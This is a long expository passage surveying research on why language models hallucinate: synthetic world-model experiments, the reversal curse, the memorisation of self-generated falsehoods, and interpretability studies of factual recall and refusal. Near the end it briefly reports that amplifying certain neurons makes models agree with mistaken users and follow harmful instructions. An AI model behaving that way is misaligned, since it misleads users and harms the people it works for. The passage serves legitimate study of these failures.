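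In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a living cat is sealed in a box with a device that has an even chance of killing it. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when it went in. When they put the question briefly, GPT-4o gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, it said 50%, the answer to the usual version. This is only one pair of prompts, but it suggests that GPT-4o had some representation of death, and that a longer, more familiar description was enough to stop the model from using it.

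## Experiments in which the researchers control the facts

Researchers can search a model's training text for a falsehood, but the full text is rarely public and is never a complete record of the truth. They can avoid both problems by inventing a small world, writing its records and training a model on them. They then know which facts were true, which ones the model saw and which it got wrong. Most of these models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the experiments show what this kind of network can learn and how it fails, not what any particular chatbot has learned.

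### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route became a line of text that gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained the transformers to predict the next direction without showing them the map. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third from random wandering.

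All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. They gave a valid route at least 96% of the time between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases.

Such scores can mislead. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore devised two stricter tests based on longer runs of moves.

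A taxi on a street with five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, illustrates the tests. If the taxi starts at corner 1, the directions "east" and "east, east, west" both take it to corner 2, so a model with a correct map must allow the same continuations after each. The sequence compression test checks whether the model does so.

The directions "east, east" take the taxi to corner 3 instead. The taxi can go east or west from both corner 2 and corner 3, so testing only the next turn can't show whether the model confuses the two corners. But it can go "west, west" only from corner 3, because from corner 2 that would take it off the end of the street. Sequence distinction tests whether the model gets such differences right. Its recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and its precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

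| Network trained on | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes in traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if, after the other route, it gave any step in any of those continuations a probability below 1%. The network trained on random wandering passed every time when they checked only the next turn, so its 50% score on the full test does not mean that half its turns were wrong.

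Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that reconstructs the map implied by the network's routes, adding a false street only when a route makes no sense without one. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the same rate as the network's own. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes in following a correct map.

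A map with some streets missing would not explain the errors either, because it would lack the same streets whichever way the taxi arrived. A network that fails the compression test treats different turns as possible at the same intersection, depending on the route so far. This is closer to having many partial maps that disagree with one another than to having one incomplete world model.

This network was trained only on shortest taxi routes. To test it, the researchers sometimes forced a detour by replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. In the experiment, 1% was the chance of a detour at each turn. Routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes would include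 at least one detour. About a third of all routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The network trained on random wandering still gave valid routes 97% of the time when the chance of a detour was 50%. The news release's statement that detours made all the navigation models fail is therefore too strong.

Longer training helps as well. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained an ordinary transformer on the same random routes for six passes through the data instead of one. With a 75% chance of a detour, 85% of its routes were valid. Another network was also trained to predict its own next internal state, which encourages it to summarise where it is. It reached 95%, but still gave identical continuations for only 71% of pairs of routes to the same place. Training a network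 to predict several turns ahead also raised validity under detours to 95%, but hardly changed the compression score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this kind of training did improve compression, but made distinction slightly worse. The incoherent maps were therefore partly a result of how the networks were trained, not a fixed limit of transformers.

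Full-sized language models can be incoherent in the same way. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat, and it solved all of them when the clues fixed every seat. They then gave it pairs of clue sets that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases.

### Game boards and robots inside the network

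The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello, which Marcus accepts as an exception. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games. The network was given only the list of squares played, with no board, rules or colours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

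To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a second network without any game that began with it. The second network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it could not have been simply looking up stored games.

They then trained probes, small programs that read some property from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues also edited the internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. If the network used this representation to predict moves, its predictions should then fit the altered board. They nearly did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions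 had stayed the same. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Training games can't have led to those boards, so the result is hard to explain as recombination of familiar games.

A simpler kind of probe had failed at first, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that it works well when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model represented the board in a form that the researchers had not thought to look for, which is a reason for caution about Marcus's complaint that nobody can point to a model's data structures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found board layouts in seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

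However, a network can play illegal moves even when a probe can read the board from its activations. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 110,000 games from human championships. A probe could read the board from this network with an error rate under 10%, but the network scored 0% on Vafa and colleagues' compression test. When each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal move, only 5% of its games stayed legal. The network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and continued to play legally after almost every such replacement. This difference may be because random games include bad moves that champions avoid, but there were also far more random games than championship games.

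The taxi networks also contained information that they did not use consistently. A probe could read the current intersection with at least 91% accuracy, even from the network that scored 10% on compression.

Another objection is that the Othello network may work out its board using a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules instead of one coherent procedure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found this. One rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain square and the next square is occupied, a particular disc has probably flipped. Enough rules like this could produce a nearly correct board that a probe could read and researchers could edit. Describing the network as having a board is therefore compatible with describing it as a bag of heuristics in familiar positions, and the two descriptions lead to different predictions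 only in positions the rules don't cover.

Vafa and colleagues found some support for the objection. They further trained Othello networks to output the whole board, and the predicted boards often had wrong discs but allowed exactly the right legal moves. The networks had apparently kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move.

They also trained networks on small sets of made-up yes-or-no labels that depended only on the board, and checked whether two move sequences leading to the same board got the same answer. A transformer that had learned Othello did no better than an untrained one. But this test may understate what the network had learned. In other tests, learning Othello first raised a transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs, so it had learned a lot about the board.

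The virtual robot study mentioned earlier faced a different problem, because a probe may compute something itself instead of reading it from the network. Charles Jin of MIT trained a language model on programs in Karel, a simple language for moving a robot around a grid. According to Communications of the ACM, the model first produced random instructions, then learned the language's grammar, and began to write mostly correct programs only about three-quarters of the way through training. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model's internal activity.

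To test whether the probe was interpreting the programs by itself, Jin changed the meanings of the instructions, so that "turn left" might mean "turn right", for example. A probe that was doing the interpreting could learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones, but this probe did not adapt. This suggests that the model was tracking the robot under the original meanings, and is fairly strong evidence that the model was more than a huge lookup table.

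### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study also asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer to predict the next positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as

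F = G × m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time from a simple model that had the true masses and positions. The network had therefore made accurate predictions without learning the law that generated the data.

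But predicting an orbit does not require that law. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the network's design made the task harder. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn that neighbouring positions are close together. They gave their own transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

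A transformer that could see 100 past positions represented the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Another could see only the last two positions, which are enough to calculate the next one from the force, and it represented the force almost perfectly. The first predicted orbits more accurately. These results come from probes, so they don't prove that the networks used the information the probes found. But they suggest that a network can have a good model of its data that isn't the one the researchers were looking for. The first transformer would fail a test of gravity because its model is Keplerian, and anyone who saw only the failure might conclude that it had no model.

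Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law many times. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it for the forces at the remaining positions. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models may have had the relevant knowledge but not recognised that it applied.

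### Teaching a model facts one at a time

In other experiments, researchers teach a model arbitrary facts instead of facts that follow rules, so that they know how often each one appeared. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem that ties hallucination to the singleton rate. They trained simple word-sequence models and fine-tuned transformers on artificial data, varying how many facts appeared exactly once. As the theorem predicts, hallucinations became more common as the singleton rate rose.

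Miao and Kearns also made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In the earlier birthday example, a calibrated model guesses 20% of the time. If repetition halved how often it guessed, the model would make about half as many errors, though it would be less faithful to real text. The same relationship between calibration and hallucination appeared in transformers and in simple word-sequence models, which have no world model, so errors of this kind don't show whether a model has one.

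In *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on short biographies of invented people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer, and tracked the models' errors during training. Learning had three phases. The models first learned which answers were common for each kind of question. Their performance then stopped improving for a long time, while they formed the internal circuits that would later connect names with facts. In the third phase, they learned facts about individuals.

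In the first two phases, a network behaves as the compression account predicts. Zucchet and colleagues found that hallucination emerged at the same time as knowledge. As the networks learned facts about the people in the training data, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. They apparently developed a tendency to answer from any name while learning to answer from familiar ones.

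The researchers then tried to add facts about new people to a trained network. This quickly damaged its recall of facts about the earlier people. A model can therefore get a fact wrong that it once had right solely because of the order of its training data, even if nothing in the new data contradicts that fact.

### The reversal curse

Another experiment with invented facts seemed to show that models store word sequences instead of facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 and Llama on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then answer questions about what Hawthorne had composed. But when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they almost always answered incorrectly, and they assigned his name no higher probability than a random name.

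The same gap appeared with real facts. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they named the parent and asked for the child, it was correct only 33% of the time. Far more text discusses Tom Cruise than his mother, so the order of names in the training text probably explains much of this difference, but how familiar each name was could matter too. The invented facts are better evidence because the researchers controlled the order.

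The recombination account would predict this result. If a model had learned how a person and a piece of music are related, the order of the words should not matter. But the result does not show that the model represents only word order. A printed phone book correctly records who has which number, but it is nearly useless for finding a number's owner because it is sorted by name. A network could likewise hold real information about Hawthorne that it can reach only through the name.

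The models could also make the reverse inference when the sentence was in the prompt, so in some practical sense they could treat the two statements as equivalent. However, they had no way to do this with facts stored in their weights.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that it largely disappears if a model also trains on reversed copies of the text that keep names intact. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues also reduced it by having models draw the reverse inferences from sentences in their prompts, then adding those inferences to the training data. A model that writes out its reasoning can also work around the curse by listing likely composers and checking each one. The curse is therefore not a general inability to reason in both directions, though it still occurs when a model has seen a fact in only one direction and must recall it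 immediately.

### Seeing, remembering and predicting

HalluWorld, the benchmark of tile worlds, chess positions and command-line records described earlier, applies the same kind of control to commercial models. Liu and colleagues can't know what these models saw in training, but they control what the prompt reveals. The table gives error rates for two of the models they tested, both with extended reasoning.

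| World and question | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles: what is in view | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Tiles: what was seen earlier | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Tiles: what will happen | 25.3% | 25.2% |
| Chess: the current position | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Chess: earlier moves, without a board | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Chess: the position after further moves | 1.0% | 48.0% |
| Command line: what is in view | 0.9% | 9.5% |
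| Command line: questions that may have no answer | 23.1% | 39.4% |

The tile worlds show the gap between seeing and predicting described earlier, but the chess results show it less clearly. GPT-5.5 made almost no errors in chess, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 got nearly half the predictions wrong, so no single level of "world-modelling ability" fits both models. Claude Opus 4.6's errors about the current position are less strange than they look, because the questions covered whether a piece was defended or could capture another, not just where it stood.

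The tile worlds also show where the predictions fail. In one level, objects drift along a river and a notice gives their original positions. The models tended to repeat those positions instead of calculating where the objects had drifted. In another, a signpost contradicted what was visible, and it partly misled even strong models. A system that relies too much on text in its prompt would be expected to make both errors. But accurate notices could also increase errors. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers 42.0% of the time when a notice correctly described the rules and 28.4% of the time when there was no notice, so simple copying can't be the whole explanation.

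GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong without extended reasoning and 0.3% wrong with it, though part of the gap may reflect the shorter limit on answers without reasoning. The weights evidently held enough knowledge of chess to answer the questions, but the model had to work through the position step by step to use it. An error in a quick answer is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. In the tile worlds, however, reasoning made predictions slightly worse for both Claude models tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that it gave the models more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate events.

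### Inventions that a model later remembers

A model can also learn false statements from its own reasoning during training. Atmakuru and Goyal studied this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. Developers often train models by having them write out their reasoning and rewarding them when the final answer is correct. The reward makes the whole text more probable, including any false statements in it. In the paper's illustration, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, takes this back, and then correctly answers that Everest is the highest mountain, so the training rewards the remark about Arizona along with the answer.

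Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models in this way on trivia questions and on questions about a set of stories and articles. They collected false statements from the rewarded reasoning and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood among four options. Their measure of memorisation for a falsehood h is

m(h) = (average recall of h after the rewarded update) − (recall of h just before it),

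where recall means choosing the falsehood. It rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points. For comparison, they used false statements that the same models had made about questions left out of the training, and recall of these rose by only 0.17 points. The reward therefore caused most of the increase, and not some general change in the models.

In the trivia experiments, the models memorised false statements they had retracted about as strongly as those they had not, with a gap of at most 0.18 points for any model. Memorisation was strongest for hard questions. The training method compares several attempts at the same question, and when only one or two succeed, it reinforces those more heavily, along with any false statements they contain.

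The increase of 4.83 points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. However, the probability that the models assigned to the false statements as free text also rose sharply after the rewarded update. In another version of the test, where the correct answer was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the update than before. Between a quarter and just over half of the sentences of reasoning contained false statements, depending on the model and the questions. A second round of training did not generally remove what the models had memorised.

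A model can thus come to repeat a claim that it first invented. If a model trained in this way later places Everest in Arizona, it may repeat the statement in the same form each time, as if copying it from a document. A search of the text that its developers collected would find no source, because the model generated the source itself.

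## What happens inside the model when it gets a fact wrong

When GPT-J wrongly gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace, it may have been naming a typical city or using something it had learned about Mitchell. The answer is the same either way, but the computation should differ. Researchers can examine that computation in any model whose weights they have.

### How a model recalls a fact

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token in the text.

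Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right answer, "Apple". They took about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, disabled different parts of the network and measured what changed. They found that recall has three main steps:

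1. Early layers enrich the subject. The feed-forward parts add information about the subject to the hidden state of the last token in its name. When the researchers translated the hidden state for "Iron Man" into the words it most favoured, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early feed-forward parts of GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%.
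2. Attention in the middle and upper layers carries information to the last token, first from the words that state the relation ("is owned by") and then from the subject. When the researchers blocked the subject's information at this stage, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the answer. For 68% of the sentences in GPT-2, at least one attention update favoured the model's final answer above every other word. In the subject's own hidden state, that word had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates.

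This resembles lookup more than Hinton's or Marcus's description suggests. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head (one unit of the attention part) already linked the subject's name to the answer, much as an index links a name to a page. But a database search returns one entry, while these models first gather many words connected with the subject and then select one. Those words could be part of a representation of who Iron Man is, or just words that often appear near the name. The three steps therefore fit both the world-model account and the recombination account.

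### Errors that depend on the subject and errors that don't

Geva and colleagues looked only at right answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to study wrong ones in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They gave two small open base models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". To complete each sentence correctly, the models had to name a person's father, mother or spouse, or give the person's date of birth.

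For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. If P is the set of probabilities before the block, Q the set after it and M the average of the two, the shift is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The shift is 0 if the block changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no tokens in common. Suppose a model splits its probability between two names, 90% to 10%. If the block changes the split to 80% to 20%, the shift is 0.01. If the block reverses the split, the shift is 0.53.

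Cheang and colleagues used the average shift for right answers as their threshold. A wrong answer with a larger shift is an associated hallucination, because it depends heavily on the subject. Any other wrong answer is an unassociated hallucination. They illustrate the difference with birthplaces. A model that places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago is drawing on a real connection between Obama and the city, while a model that places the unknown Brenda Johnston's birth in Portland is just naming a city. (The test itself had no questions about birthplaces.)

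| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated hallucinations, but inside the model these looked very much like right answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that strong attention to the subject is partly built into the definition of an associated hallucination. But they also corrupted the hidden states of the subject and the last token, one layer at a time, and found that the layers that mattered for right answers also mattered for associated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations depended much less on any of those layers.

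In the early layers, the hidden states of the last token were similar for all the sentences. By layer 25, as information about different people reached that token, the average similarity had dropped to about 0.2 among right answers and among associated hallucinations. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations, which seem to have come mainly from the wording that the questions shared.

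How well known the person was made a large difference. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages:

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues warn that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial part of the errors users see, since users probably ask more often about well-known people. But even for the most viewed subjects, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common.

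The popularity figures also help rule out the possibility that associated hallucinations are guesses based on surnames. People often share a surname with their father, so a model could guess a father's name without having learned anything about the person in the question. Blocking attention to the person's name would disrupt that guess, so the test would label it associated. Such guesses should be about as common for obscure people as for famous ones, but associated hallucinations were far rarer for obscure people.

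### What the two types of error mean for the four accounts

Unassociated hallucinations fit the compression account, since the model gives an answer typical for that kind of question. But like DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, they are weak evidence against a world model, because a model could hardly infer most of these names and dates from other facts about the person.

Associated hallucinations are harder to assign to one account. A model might identify the right person but retrieve the wrong fact. It might produce a name that often appears near the subject's, as the recombination account predicts. Or it might infer the answer from incomplete knowledge of the person. In all three cases, the answer would depend on the subject, so the blocking test cannot distinguish them.

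Based on the test, Marcus's claim that true and false outputs come from the same process seems right for associated hallucinations, which use the same recall path as correct answers. The claim is less accurate for unassociated hallucinations, where the model uses that path much less.

The two types of error are also not sharply divided. The threshold between them is an average over right answers, so some right answers fall below it too. A wrong answer could therefore depend on the subject as much as many right answers do and still count as unassociated. With a lower threshold, more than 16% of LLaMA's errors would count as associated. Both models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a larger model that had learned more about obscure people might make fewer unassociated errors.

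### Do hidden states show whether an answer is true?

Many researchers have trained probes to detect false answers from a model's hidden states, and some concluded that models represent whether their own statements are true. Cheang and colleagues tested whether such detectors work on both types of error. The score below is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

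| What the detector used (LLaMA-3-8B) | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The number of views a person's Wikipedia page gets (last row) contains no information about whether a particular answer is true, yet it detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the hidden states did. A detector can therefore score highly just by picking up whether the model has learned much about the subject, and the scores in the other rows may partly reflect this.

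Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions it had got wrong while still answering those it had got right. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model declined 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly, so it could not distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers. Training on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for questions of that type only to 33%.

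They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the results well, with two qualifications. The best detector scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations, which is poor but clearly above chance, so the hidden states do contain some further information. The labelling method may also have made these errors harder to detect by selecting confident ones. Associated hallucinations, like right answers, usually had most of their probability on a few options, and a detector based on probability would miss such errors whatever their cause.

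Earlier work had found a similar pattern without blocking attention. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. A classifier could use the hidden states to recognise questions where a model gave many different answers, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90. It scored only 0.59 to 0.67 at recognising questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

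Orgad and colleagues also found that the truth signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. But a detector trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's output probabilities on another. The researchers suggest that models have several signals, each tied to a particular skill, instead of one general representation of truth.

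It is still unclear whether researchers can read correctness from a model's hidden states. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies errors on financial questions, treats this as established. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluSAE* that the internal activity behind false answers in Gemma-2-9B differs sharply from that behind true ones in the late layers. They did not test associated and unassociated hallucinations separately, so their detector could also be picking up whether the model is recalling anything.

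### How a model registers familiar names

If hidden states reflect recall, they might help determine whether the model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, respond to one recognisable thing.

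The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

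These examples could mean that the feature only detects odd wording. To check this, Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on 283 real songs released after their training data ended, and features for unknown names were again more active. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a new title is also an unfamiliar string of words. Familiar names and known facts usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of the two the feature tracks.

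The features affect whether a model answers. When the researchers added the "unknown" feature to the hidden states of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things. Removing that feature's pattern from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature had a smaller effect but could produce hallucinations. For example, the model normally declined a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the feature was added.

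The "unknown" feature also reduced how much answer-extracting heads attended to the name, while the "known" feature increased it. Familiarity therefore seems to regulate the recall path that Geva and colleagues described. This may also help explain why LLaMA made so little use of the subject when it gave unassociated answers about obscure people. But the additions were very large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

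Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, before post-training had taught the models to decline questions, so post-training apparently used a signal that was already there. In a chat model, they also found a feature that predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.73. This feature was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

### A refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

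In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for the model, made up of 30 million features, and used it to trace which features promoted or inhibited each other on a given prompt. They then tested the results by changing those features in the real model.

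Researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, a question about a name unfamiliar to the model. Given the question as plain text to continue, as a base model would, Claude completed it with "Pickleball". In the assistant format, it replied with an apology and said it could not find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this refusal. They seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them.

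When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated these "known" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features for Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the model cannot retrieve the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and the model declined to answer when the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough.

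Claude failed to produce a correct title for either researcher but hallucinated only for Karpathy. An assistant's hallucinations are therefore a biased sample of the gaps in what it has learned, because they leave out gaps where the model declines to answer and over-represent those that involve familiar names. The circuit also doesn't explain why Claude chose that title. Lindsey and colleagues call it a reasonable guess, since both Karpathy and the paper are known for deep learning. Claude could have reached it from knowledge of Karpathy's field or from words that often appear near Karpathy's name.

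Larger open models also seem to have an internal tendency to answer regardless of what they have learned. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that they could predict many hallucinations from fewer than one in a thousand neurons, the individual units of a network.

In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier using these neurons correctly labelled 83% of trivia answers as true or false, compared with 68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", it was right 97% of the time, compared with 70% for random neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, it was right only 43% of the time on invented things.

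When Gao and colleagues amplified these neurons, the models were generally more willing to accept false premises, agree with mistaken users and follow harmful instructions. The neurons therefore seem to promote compliance in general. They also predicted hallucinations in the base versions of the models, so post-training did not create them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested one classifier on several sets of questions but did not directly compare the neurons that predict errors in each set.

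### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

The Claude study also contains some of the clearest evidence that a language model can infer an answer through an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests that Claude didn't rely only on an association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together.

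The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento". The prompt still named Dallas and did not mention California, so it is very hard to explain this answer as an association with the words of the prompt. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though it needed stronger interventions.

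The model answers a question about Dallas using an internal representation of Texas, which the prompt never names. By the definition used here, that is a small piece of a world model. A defender of the lookup account could call this two lookups in a row, but the second lookup would still depend on that representation.

The swap also artificially produced the kind of error that the world-model account predicts. "Sacramento" is wrong, but it follows correctly from the false premise that Dallas is in California. A model that had learned the wrong state for a city could make the same kind of error without any intervention. The experiment doesn't show how many real hallucinations arise this way. The researchers also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside the path through Texas, so inference and association can both contribute to the same answer.

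The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The substitute only approximates Claude, and even the successful cases describe a small part of its computation. Some of the refusal experiments gave unexpected results. For instance, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The examples show that these mechanisms exist, but not how often Claude uses them.

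### Right answers that a model doesn't give

A model can also answer wrongly when its weights contain the right answer. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each question 30 times, then used their classifier to choose among the answers. On questions a model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, this could raise accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over its usual answer. The hidden states contained information favouring the right answer that the model's usual answer did not reflect.

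Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this hidden knowledge more precisely. They collected right and wrong candidate answers to each question and formed every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. Their measure of knowledge is

K = pairs with the right answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs.

They calculated K from a model's output, such as the probability it gives to each answer, and again from a classifier that reads its hidden states. If the classifier's K is higher than every K calculated from the output, the model has hidden knowledge.

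When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW". B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Probability that the model produces it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.065 |
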